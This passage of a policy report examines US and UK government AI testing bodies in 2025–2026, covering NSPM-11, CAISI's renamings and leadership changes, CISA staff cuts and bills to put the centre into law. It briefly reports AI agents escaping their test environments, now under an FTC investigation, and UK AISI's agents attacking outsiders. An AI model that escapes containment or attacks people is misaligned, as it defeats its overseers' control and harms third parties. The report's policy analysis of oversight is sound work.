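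Biden's memorandum had made the Commerce Department's institute the main government contact for developers who wanted their models tested. It also required the NSA to build classified tests of models' offensive cyber abilities. So the NSA was already testing models before Trump's order, but a civilian body managed the relationship with companies.

NSPM-11 calls for safeguards as well as speed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, notes that it requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing and verification, and bans unlawful surveillance of American citizens. Klare sees the memorandum and EO 14409 as signs of a more cautious approach. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the memorandum of paying only lip service to civil liberties.

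Both readings have some support, because the testing in NSPM-11 is meant to help the military adopt AI. The memorandum calls for systems that work reliably and don't leak secrets, so that soldiers can use more of them. Such a test might show that a targeting system fails in fog, but it wouldn't assess whether the world would be safer if neither side had the system. The testing is useful and prevents accidents, but it is part of a race strategy.

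Companies that want limits on military use are also less able to insist on them. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end agreements with suppliers that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The law firm adds that the Pentagon will soon update its main policy on autonomous weapons.

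### Nuclear weapons scientists and the test ban

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case in which the same experts served an arms race and helped to limit it. After the Second World War, the US Atomic Energy Commission built and tested bombs, and was also the agency that informed the public about the dangers of the tests. In the 1950s it falsely assured people living near the Nevada test site that fallout posed no danger to them. Because its main job was to develop weapons, it had a strong reason to play down their harms.

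The commission's laboratories also held most of the knowledge needed to detect a secret test. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that a network of roughly 180 stations could police a ban on all but fairly small explosions. New data from American underground tests then suggested this was too optimistic. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND and an ally of the bomb designer Edward Teller, calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The result suited Teller, who opposed a test ban, but it was largely correct. A 1966 experiment in a salt cavity reduced the signal about 70-fold.

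The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. A week after it took effect, the United States launched the first Vela satellites to watch for explosions in space, with detectors that the weapons laboratories Los Alamos and Sandia had built. In 1988, Los Alamos scientists helped measure a Soviet explosion at the Soviet test site, while Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. Two years later, the Senate approved a treaty limiting the size of underground tests.

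Expertise built for military competition also helped with cooperation, but mainly after political leaders had asked for verification and paid for it. Independent scientists also helped. From the early 1960s, American defence money funded a worldwide network of about 120 earthquake stations whose data anyone could use, so university seismologists could check the weapons laboratories' claims about hidden nuclear tests. In 1986, an American environmental group agreed with Soviet scientists to put instruments near the main Soviet test site.

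The comparison with nuclear testing supports letting security agencies pay for research on verification, as long as much of the research is open. It gives less support to having one secretive agency define the danger, measure it and report on it. AI verification would also be harder in one respect, because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, while a training run looks from outside much like any other work in a data centre.

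### Why security agencies should be involved

A civilian tester can find that a model writes working attack code, but the NSA or GCHQ knows which systems hostile states are trying to enter and whether that code would get them in. The NSA also employs far more cyber specialists than CAISI, whose budget would pay for fewer than 100 people at private-sector salaries. Keeping security agencies out of testing would exclude many of a government's best experts.

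Some results are dangerous to publish. If a report explains which step of a pathogen protocol a model gets right, a terrorist could learn where to ask for help. An attacker may be able to work out what the government isn't watching even from a list of what the tests cover. UK AISI therefore publishes scores and general methods but withholds details, and it has still reported a lot of bad news.

A security mandate may also protect testers from budget cuts, since politicians who dislike regulation usually support national security. Twenty months after it changed its name, Britain's institute was promised another £120 million. In the United States, a security focus does not seem to have helped the civilian centre, whose budget is still small despite a series of security-minded orders. If the "security" label does bring in money, it may go to agencies that were already well funded.

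People who want to keep testing civilian can answer that the NSA can contribute its expertise by advising a civilian body, without running the programme. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, has argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reports. UK AISI works roughly this way with the NCSC. This arrangement would be harder in the United States, where CAISI is so small that the NSA might dominate it even as an adviser.

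### How to tell safety testing from support for racing

Testers' actions are better evidence than officials' statements, because the same official can sincerely want both safety testing and success in military competition. AFCEA's *NSA Motivated by Threat Posed by China* (2026) reports that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, has said that the agency wants access to "all the models", and also that the race with China is one "that we absolutely must win".

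A testing programme that mainly served safety would look for dangers that have no military use, and would tell a software maker about a flaw even when its own side could exploit it. It would publish some unfavourable results about its own country's models, and a bad result would sometimes delay its government's use of a model. A programme that mainly supported racing would rarely do these things, and would treat a high score on a test of attack capabilities as a reason to get the model sooner.

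| What to look for | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Testers don't also carry out attacks | The NSA does both | The institute is separate from GCHQ but works with it |
| Tests cover dangers with little military value | The classified benchmark covers only cyber; the Commerce Department's centre has worked on chemistry | Yes, including loss of control and persuasion |
| Testers publish bad news about models from home or from allies | Very little since June 2026 | Often |
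| Flaws go to people who can fix them | Gold Eagle exists for this, but there are no public figures | The institute reports weak safeguards to developers |
| A bad result delays the government's own use | No public case of a test doing so | No public case |

Judging by these signs, British testing is still mainly about safety. That focus is easier for Britain to maintain because most of the models its testers criticise belong to American companies. It would be harder to maintain if the institute found a serious fault in a system the Ministry of Defence wanted to buy.

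The American evidence is more mixed. The June order against Anthropic briefly cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, according to Defense One, so the government was at least willing to accept some disruption to its own operations. But the loss of access was a side effect of a trade restriction, not the result of testers deciding that the model was too dangerous for the NSA. The classified benchmark, the exclusion of open models and the halt to publication all fit a racing strategy somewhat better than a safety strategy, but each also has an innocent explanation.

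The answer depends largely on whether the framework forbids the NSA from using submitted models for anything except testing, and on how many of the flaws found during testing the government reports to software makers and how quickly. The government could publish this information without revealing any test questions.

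## What happened to US federal AI expertise after 2024?

The United States kept its main team of frontier AI testers after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, but the team has had very little influence on decisions. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026. Other parts of the federal government lost more. The administration closed an office of software specialists and dropped a rule that would have made developers report to the government, and the cyber-defence agency CISA lost almost a third of its staff.

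### What existed in late 2024

Most federal work on frontier AI followed from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. By late 2024 the AI Safety Institute was about a year old and had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That November the institute, a civilian body, also began chairing a new taskforce on AI and national security, where agencies with secret knowledge of weapons and hacking advised it. According to CAISI, the taskforce's first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA).

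The order also started a hiring drive, the National AI Talent Surge, which had brought in more than 200 people by July 2024. Most were hired to help agencies buy, build and use AI, not to test frontier models. They could still judge a supplier's technical claims, which many agencies had struggled to do.

The third piece was a rule that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau proposed in September 2024. It would have required companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or that had a very large computing cluster, to report to the bureau every quarter on their training plans, how they protected model weights, and what they found when they attacked their own models. The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. It was still a proposal when Biden left office.

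### Planned and actual cuts in 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The White House said the order had placed unnecessary burdens on AI companies and would stifle innovation. The AI Safety Institute survived, but the Commerce Department never finished the reporting rule, which would have given the government a legal right to developers' test results. Government testers continued to rely on what companies agreed to share.

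In February 2025, news broke of a plan to dismiss about 500 people at NIST, the institute's parent agency. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) describes the alarm this caused. The plan targeted probationary staff, who are in their first year or two in a federal job and are easier to dismiss. Such cuts are especially hard on a new field, because an institute that did most of its hiring in the past year could lose nearly everyone, while an agency that has employed chemists for decades would lose only a few of its newest.

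The actual layoffs were much smaller than the reported plan. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, puts them at 73 people across NIST, about one in seven of those the plan would have covered. That figure doesn't show how many worked at the institute, and it leaves out people who resigned or retired. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had already left in February. A presentation by NIST (2025) shows that in June the agency had acting heads in at least six offices, including finance, legal affairs and standards coordination. Some acting appointments are normal in the first months of an administration, but they meant that the institute's parent agency was also short of permanent leaders.

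The federal digital services suffered more lasting damage. These were teams of engineers and designers who fixed government software and helped agencies deal with contractors. Trump turned the best known, the US Digital Service, into the US DOGE Service, which housed Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort. It laid off about 40 of its original staff in February, and another 21 resigned together later that month. In March the government closed 18F, a similar team that worked for agencies across the government, and described its work as non-critical.

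Neither team tested frontier models, so their loss did little direct harm to evaluation, but it removed people who could tell an agency that a contractor's product didn't work. Many recruits from Biden's hiring drive also left in 2025, although there is no reliable public count.

### The first renaming and the AI Action Plan

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell 2026). He wanted the centre to evaluate and strengthen American innovation while keeping AI systems secure.

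People disagreed about how much renaming the institute changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the move as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. In *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, Stanciuc (2026) called the renaming "more than cosmetic" because the emphasis moved from safety to standards and innovation.

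MacKenzie describes the centre's daily work more accurately, while Stanciuc is more accurate about its purpose. The centre stayed within NIST and kept its voluntary agreements and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But its new instructions also included tracking international competition in AI, opposing burdensome foreign regulation, and focusing on "demonstrable risks". That focus could discourage work on loss of control, since nobody can fully demonstrate that danger until it happens.

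The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan gave CAISI considerable support. It called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and for federal agencies, including CAISI, to recruit leading AI researchers. It also put NIST in the lead on preparing for AI incidents, as Raunak and Cihon note.

The same administration had been dismissing NIST staff a few months earlier. The apparent inconsistency probably arose because officials had different aims. Those looking for savings cut whoever was easiest to dismiss, while those responsible for AI wanted a government that understood the technology. The plan couldn't resolve this conflict, because only Congress can appropriate money for new staff.

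In December 2025 the federal personnel office began a hiring drive called the US Tech Force, which aimed to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. On paper it was several times as large as Biden's drive. It was mostly for people early in their careers who would modernise government systems, so it could replace some of what the digital services had lost but was less suited to replacing senior AI researchers.

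### Three heads in four months

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the job within days. Mitchell, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the Commerce Department picked Burns and then chose someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July analysis, says instead that the White House removed Burns four days into the job.

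Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The company was then refusing to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply-chain risk. The Commerce Department did not give this reason. It thanked Burns, said it had decided to move in a different direction, and praised the "scientific leadership" of his replacement, Chris Fall.

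The reported explanation is more convincing than a concern about conflict of interest, although it rests on unnamed sources. The administration could reasonably have argued that someone who had just left Anthropic might go easy on its models, or might seem to rivals to be doing so. But officials presumably knew where Burns had worked when they made the offer, and a conflict of interest would have been a reason to set conditions then.

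Chris Fall was an experienced manager of government science who had held senior posts at the Energy Department, the Office of Naval Research and MITRE, a non-profit that runs federal research centres (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He resigned as CAISI director after three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July.

A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. Yet in April the department had introduced Fall as "the next Director" in a statement that gave no sign the arrangement was short-term. Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cites reports that the White House ousted Fall as well as Burns. There is much less public evidence for this claim about Fall than about Burns.

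Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department said it expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". Sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had none. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, which has thousands of staff.

### More agreements, less control

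During the same months, the centre gained access to more models. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. This gave it agreements with five developers, up from two in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. Transformer reports that later that month the Commerce Department removed details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

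NIST also dropped the word "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, the group of outside organisations that had worked with the institute. In May the group became the NIST AI Consortium. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) says the consortium now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption, and that its work includes promoting American AI technology. It still has a task group on testing and evaluation.

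In June, EO 14409 assigned the NSA to decide which models have cyber abilities dangerous enough for special treatment, and officials told CAISI to pause its public reports. In 2024, the NSA was an ordinary member of the taskforce that the civilian institute chaired.

### The second renaming and the Super Intelligence Force

The centre's name changed again after Trump ordered agencies on 29 September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a change unrelated to the centre's work. He argued that "artificial" was the wrong word and called the technology "superior intelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Terrill (2026) notes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

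CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The duties on NIST's website closely follow the list that SSTI, a science policy non-profit, published in 2025 after the first renaming, with "SI" in place of "AI". The first renaming came with new priorities, but the second seems to have caused some confusion and changed little else.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and others. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force answers to Trump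 and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and had no budget or legal authority of its own.

The four leaders add more political weight than expertise. They come from law, business and investment, and would need someone else to tell them whether a model is dangerous. Kupor could help the testers a lot by speeding up federal hiring. Companies may be less open with Ferguson as a coordinator because his agency, the Federal Trade Commission, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments.

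### Does it help to be close to the White House?

The Associated Press revealed in November that the centre was reporting informally to the White House. This could expose the centre's findings to political interference, but it could also bring the centre influence and money.

The hopeful view has some merit. Transformer describes the June decision to restrict Anthropic's models as the result of a struggle among people the president listened to, including Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former AI czar David Sacks. CAISI had only a marginal role in that struggle. When a testing team reports through NIST and then the Commerce Department, its results may reach the president after the decision, if at all, so a more direct line to the president could help more than hiring ten more testers.

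But informal access depends on the goodwill of whoever is in the White House, and the removal of Burns shows that White House attention can also do damage. There was little sign of extra money by November, when the Associated Press still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year. Transformer reports that a federal technology fund has lent the centre another $10 million over two years, but that increase is temporary. When the White House described its work on AI risks to the Associated Press, it cited a report it had commissioned from the president's council of science advisers, not anything from the centre.

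### CISA loses almost a third of its staff

CISA helps defend civilian networks, so it would have to deal with many of the attacks that frontier models make easier. Nearly 1,000 of its employees, almost a third of the agency, have been fired or have quit since Trump took office, according to Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. The administration has argued that CISA had strayed into policing online speech and should return to defending networks.

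Some of the people who left the agency were hard to replace. One was David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warns organisations about ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's files. State and local officials have complained of slower responses and less support. The agency also had fewer people while its work was getting harder. In August, federal agencies warned of an active threat to critical infrastructure from attackers using AI-generated code.

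CISA now wants to hire about 300 people, which would replace fewer than a third of those it lost. Starks (2026), in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*, reports that it was seeking hundreds of recruits in September. Yet the administration's 2027 budget proposes cutting more than $700 million and nearly 900 more positions from the agency. Congress has approved some earlier cuts and resisted others, so these may not take effect. Some of the 900 positions may already be empty, so adding them to the 1,000 departures could count some losses twice. The proposal might still deter good candidates, because it could eliminate the jobs they would be taking.

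CISA's leadership has been unstable too. It has had no confirmed director since Biden's term ended, and the administration removed one acting director in February 2026. Democrats have asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate the effect of the cuts and proposed a law requiring CISA to check whether it still has the skills it needs. Nobody outside the agency can currently say how much AI knowledge it lost when the 1,000 staff left.

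### Is "dismantled" the right word?

| Ability | Lost | Kept | Moved | Rebuilt or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Most public reports on American models | The core team and its voluntary agreements | The decision on dangerous cyber abilities, to the NSA | Agreements with three more developers |
| Reading evidence | The proposed reporting rule, 18F, many CISA staff | Specialists who write guidance on testing | Advice to leaders, partly to the White House | Guidance on control incidents |
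| Hiring and keeping staff | Biden's hiring drive, stable leadership | Some senior researchers | Little | The Tech Force and CISA's plan to hire 300 |

Federal expertise in testing AI survived best, and the government did not dismantle the centre that does this work. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, one of the institute's best-known early recruits, was still the centre's head of AI safety. The centre has since assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and drafted guidance on measuring uplift. NIST is taking comments on the draft until February 2027.

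But the team is small. Transformer estimates that the team's British counterpart, UK AISI, has more than three times as many staff, which would put the American centre at roughly 30 people. Transformer also notes that the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credit UK AISI with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found less, but its findings may also have been secret, or the companies may not have mentioned them.

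The government's ability to interpret evidence suffered more, mainly because the people who can do this are far from the people who make decisions. According to Transformer, Fall was briefed on what Anthropic's model could do, and the centre seems to have tested it days before the June shutdown, but the tests apparently had little influence. If this is right, the government had relevant expertise in June and mostly didn't use it, although testing a model isn't the same as checking the Amazon report that alarmed officials.

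Hiring is in the worst state. Most people who can lead a frontier testing team have worked at one of a few companies, and the Burns case suggests that a quarrel between the president and an appointee's former employer can end the appointment within a week. Candidates already have to take a large pay cut. Many would also want a director who will still be there in six months, which the centre hasn't been able to offer. The Tech Force may bring in many capable engineers, but it doesn't solve the problem of hiring people to lead testing teams.

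The cuts also affected some strategies more than others. Agreements with developers and assessments of Chinese models survived, and both are useful to a government that wants to race. Compulsory reporting and published findings about American models, which would be more useful for a pause or an international agreement, mostly did not survive. But a desire to compete with China can't explain everything. The AI Action Plan told CAISI to examine Chinese models for propaganda and censorship and to publish evaluations as appropriate, but Khanna cites a report that the centre has stopped publishing such findings.

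"Dismantled" fairly describes 18F and Biden's hiring drive, but it is too strong for CISA, which still has about two-thirds of its people, and wrong for the testing centre, which Transformer more accurately calls "sidelined". The centre could still lose its abilities without being closed, because perhaps five or six people in a team of about 30 know how to build and run the hardest tests, and a company could hire all of them in a month.

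## What lets such expertise survive a change of government?

No single protection reliably keeps government experts in place when power changes hands. Congress closed the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995 even though it had been established by law. UK AISI grew after Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024, despite having no founding law. The bodies that last seem to have several protections, and few powerful people see them as a threat.

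### What happened to three technical bodies

Congress created the OTA in 1972 to get technical advice that didn't come from the president's agencies or from lobbyists. Six senators and six representatives oversaw it, half from each party. By 1995 it had produced about 750 studies and had roughly 140 permanent staff and an annual budget of about $22 million.

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink government, and wanted to start with Congress's own budget. Critics said that the OTA's studies took too long, often more than a year, and that other bodies could do the work. Some conservatives also remembered its sceptical studies of President Reagan's missile defence plans. The House voted to save the office, in an effort led by the Republican Amo Houghton, but the final spending law gave it only enough money to close. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so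 the OTA still legally exists.

UK AISI was eight months old when Labour won the July 2024 election, and its survival wasn't guaranteed. Within weeks the new government shelved £1.3 billion of Conservative computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying its predecessors had never set the money aside. The institute already had a budget and staff, and the Conservatives had promised to hold its funding steady for the rest of the decade if it still needed the money. Labour also wanted the institute to do more. It had criticised the Conservatives for relying on voluntary agreements and promised binding rules for the most powerful models.

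This was a mild test, because both parties supported the institute, and it has yet to face a government that wants to close it. Labour said it would establish the institute in law but hasn't done so, so a hostile minister could close it without a vote in Parliament.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, has lasted much longer. Congress set it up in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and made it fully independent in 1975, because it often had to judge the department's own agencies. Its five members serve five-year terms, and no more than three can be from one party. The board finds the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes but can't order them. The transport secretary has to reply to its recommendations within 90 days.

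Even this arrangement doesn't fully protect board members. In May 2025 President Trump removed Alvin Brown, a Democratic member, although the law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The board kept its expertise, and its staff continued investigating the January collision over Washington that had killed 67 people.

The OTA and the NTSB both had a founding law and a balance between the parties, so neither protection explains why only the NTSB survived. The NTSB's work is harder to do without, because every crash creates a public demand for an explanation. The OTA mostly advised on contested policies, and nothing visibly went wrong on the day it closed. AI testers do both kinds of work. Finding out how an agent escaped is a lot like investigating a crash, but advising whether to pause development would make the kind of enemies the OTA had.

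### Which protections hold up?

A president cannot abolish a body by order if a law established it. Trump could revoke Biden's AI order on his first day in office because Congress had not written it into law. But a legislature can stop funding a body without repealing the law that created it, as Congress did with the OTA.

Multi-year funding is meant to prevent that. It helped in Britain, but it did much less for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American agency that polices lenders. The bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress can't cut its funding through the annual budget. But secure funding doesn't help much when the person in charge doesn't want to spend it. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head, a Trump appointee, declined to request any money for the next quarter, and that July Congress cut the most it could draw by almost half.

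Civil-service protection lets experts keep their jobs when their minister changes. British ministers can't replace officials with political allies, so UK AISI's testers had little reason to fear for their jobs when the government changed in 2024. Most American civil servants have some protection, but new recruits don't, which made them the easiest to dismiss in 2025. Trump has revived a plan to make people in policy-related posts easier to fire, which officials estimated would cover about 50,000 people.

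The America First Policy Institute complains that strong job protection discourages agencies from hiring, because dismissing someone is difficult and risky. Special hiring rules avoid this problem and allow higher pay, but the jobs are often fixed-term. A new government can easily remove a team on two-year contracts by letting the contracts run out.

Belonging to an established agency gives a new team lawyers, buildings and a reputation. The American AI testing centre is part of NIST, which was founded in 1901, and this has probably helped it survive repeated changes of leader. But 18F, the government's software team, closed even though its parent agency dated from 1949. An agency under pressure may even prefer to cut its newest unit.

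Loyal users can defend a body from outside. Airlines, pilots and bereaved families all want the NTSB's findings, whereas the OTA worked mainly for committee chairs, many of whom had just lost their majority. The testing centre's users include OpenAI, which has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. But CISA lost almost a third of its staff despite complaints about the cuts from state and local officials who relied on it. And if a testing centre survives because developers like it, it has a reason to keep them happy.

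Support from several parties helped UK AISI survive, but it wasn't enough to save the OTA. Some Republicans supported the OTA, but its supporters were too few or didn't care enough to win. A body with broad but mild support can still be closed if a few people badly want the savings.

Duplicating expertise across several bodies limits the damage when one closes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, began doing technology assessments in 2002 and created a science and technology team in 2019. But duplication also gave critics of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) one of their best arguments for closing it.

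Having experts in a second government body offers less protection if the same person controls both bodies. If each body has a 30 percent chance of losing its testers after an election, and the risks are independent, the chance that both lose them is 9 percent. If one president decides what happens to both, that chance could be close to 30 percent. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department's testing centre, an NSA centre and CISA jointly wrote the October guidance on AI incidents. The overlap would help if one agency neglected the subject, but all three answer to the same president.

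### Bills to put the American centre into law

Members of Congress have been trying to give the centre a founding law since 2024. That September, a House committee considered a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat (*Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*). A Senate version got through committee, but its supporters failed to attach it to that year's defence bill. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) attributes the failure partly to objections from a few Republicans, including Ted Cruz, who now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. Both bills expired when that Congress ended.

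Three proposals would establish the centre: the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) and a broader House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main terms | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Young and Blackburn (Republicans), Cantwell and Hickenlooper (Democrats) | A centre in NIST that helps companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices | Referred to Cruz's committee, 26 February |
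| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Obernolte and Babin (Republicans), Foushee (Democrat) | $20 million a year for 2027–2032, voluntary testing, no regulatory powers | Unanimous committee approval, 25 June |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | $300 million over 2027–2029, rules for frontier models, an override of many state AI laws | Discussion draft, 2 June |

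The $300 million figure comes from Cybersecurity Dive, which also reports that the draft would let the centre pay technical experts more than the usual government limits allow.

The AI Security and Innovation Act has gone furthest. Its 16 June text would have the centre test models for cyber, chemical, biological, nuclear and other risks through voluntary agreements with developers. The centre's director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That access could have mattered in June, when the government shut down Anthropic's models with little apparent input from the centre.

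Other terms would leave the centre exposed. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the text sets no fixed term or limit on removal, so a director could lose the job as quickly as Collin Burns did. The centre could choose whether to publish test results, but it would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer had supplied. No federal or state government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. Companies might share more under those conditions, but a tester who found something alarming in a company's files might be unable to get a regulator to act on it.

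The text also allows at most 15 specially paid experts. Each could earn up to the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000, so all 15 would cost less than $4.5 million of the $20 million budget. The centre would therefore reach the cap long before it ran out of money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the funding "insufficient" and proposed amendments for $100 million a year and no cap on experts, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Even $20 million would double the current budget, but the text would only authorise that money, and Congress would have to vote each year to provide it.

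House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* records that the committee adopted a revised text before approving the bill, so some details may have changed. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists nothing after the committee vote. The bill will expire if it hasn't passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027.

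The next Congress could well try again. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The science committee's senior Democrat called the bill "critical legislation" (Lofgren, 2026, *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*). The White House isn't obviously opposed to a stronger centre. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that the centre could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026). A narrow bill therefore has a reasonable chance, but one that gave the centre power to block models could face a veto, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities to override it.

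### Why some conservatives want a ban written in

The America First Policy Institute wants a founding law for the centre partly because it expects its opponents to return to power. It fears that a future administration could use the centre to impose diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes on AI developers, so it wants Congress to limit the centre to national security and objective measurement and to bar it from DEI work.

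The institute acknowledges that the centre never did any DEI work, but it points to NIST's 2023 risk framework, which included guidance for developers on dealing with harmful biases against demographic groups, and to a 2024 memorandum in which Biden asked the centre to arrange voluntary testing for discrimination as well as for security risks. It makes a similar argument for giving a State Department bureau a founding law, warning that a future administration could otherwise dismantle the bureau, as Biden did with Trump's 1776 Commission on patriotic education.

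This fear is reasonable in principle, because a body that can examine every leading model would be useful to a government of any party that wanted to influence what models say. But a ban on "DEI" could cover too much. If an agency wanted to know whether a model wrongly rejected more benefit claims from disabled people, the centre might refuse to measure it, even though this is a question about accuracy.

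Democrats could write their own list, which might forbid the centre to lobby against foreign regulation, one of the jobs the America First Policy Institute wants it to do. Each party would then protect its own version of the centre, and the next majority would have a reason to change the law. A short mandate that both parties could accept would probably last longer, even if it satisfied neither.

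### Can states, allies and private evaluators serve as backups?

American states have become more active on AI as Congress has stalled. In September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The same month, California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state schemes to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Because one state is Democratic and the other Republican, a swing toward either party would be unlikely to end all these efforts.

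State governments change too, though, and California will have a new governor in January. Congress could also remove the backup by overriding state laws. The Great American AI Act, OpenAI's blueprint and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would all do this. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's language on state laws. If Congress overrides state rules and a later president neglects the federal centre, the country could end up with less oversight than it has now.

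American voters don't control allied institutes, which makes these institutes a more independent backup. UK AISI could keep methods and software in use while an American team shrank, and might hire some of the people who left. The House bill would allow the American centre to exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in adversary countries. But Britain's early access to American models depends partly on American goodwill, as the 17-day interruption in September showed. An administration hostile to testing at home might well obstruct UK AISI's testing too.

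Independent evaluators can also employ former government testers, which helps because teams are much harder to save than documents. Anyone can still read the OTA's studies, which Princeton University keeps online, but the people who wrote them dispersed, and a new office would have to start again. If a dozen experienced testers were working at METR or a university, a later government could rebuild in months by hiring them back. In the meantime, the evaluators' dependence on developers for access would limit what the testers could do.

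None of these backups can replace what only a national government has. OpenAI lists classified intelligence, expertise in defending against weapons of mass destruction, secure computing and the ability to coordinate with other countries. A tester who leaves the government keeps their skills but loses access to the intelligence needed to decide what to test for. National powers can't move elsewhere either. California can fine a developer, but it can't impose export controls or sign a treaty with China.

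The backups therefore suit some strategies better than others. They could preserve much public knowledge during a race that the government didn't want anyone to question, and they could help a later government prepare for a pause. But they couldn't enforce a pause or verify an international agreement, because both need a government that can act for the whole country.

### Protection from politicians weakens democratic control

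Rules that protect testers from a hostile politician also make justified corrections harder. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's AI order, and voters elected Trump. A democracy has to let an elected government change policy, even though people may think the repeal was a mistake. Testers also make mistakes. When UK AISI's agents attacked outsiders in July 2026, ministers needed to be able to step in if the institute hadn't fixed the problem itself. If an industry captured a well-protected body, the protections would also make the capture harder to undo.

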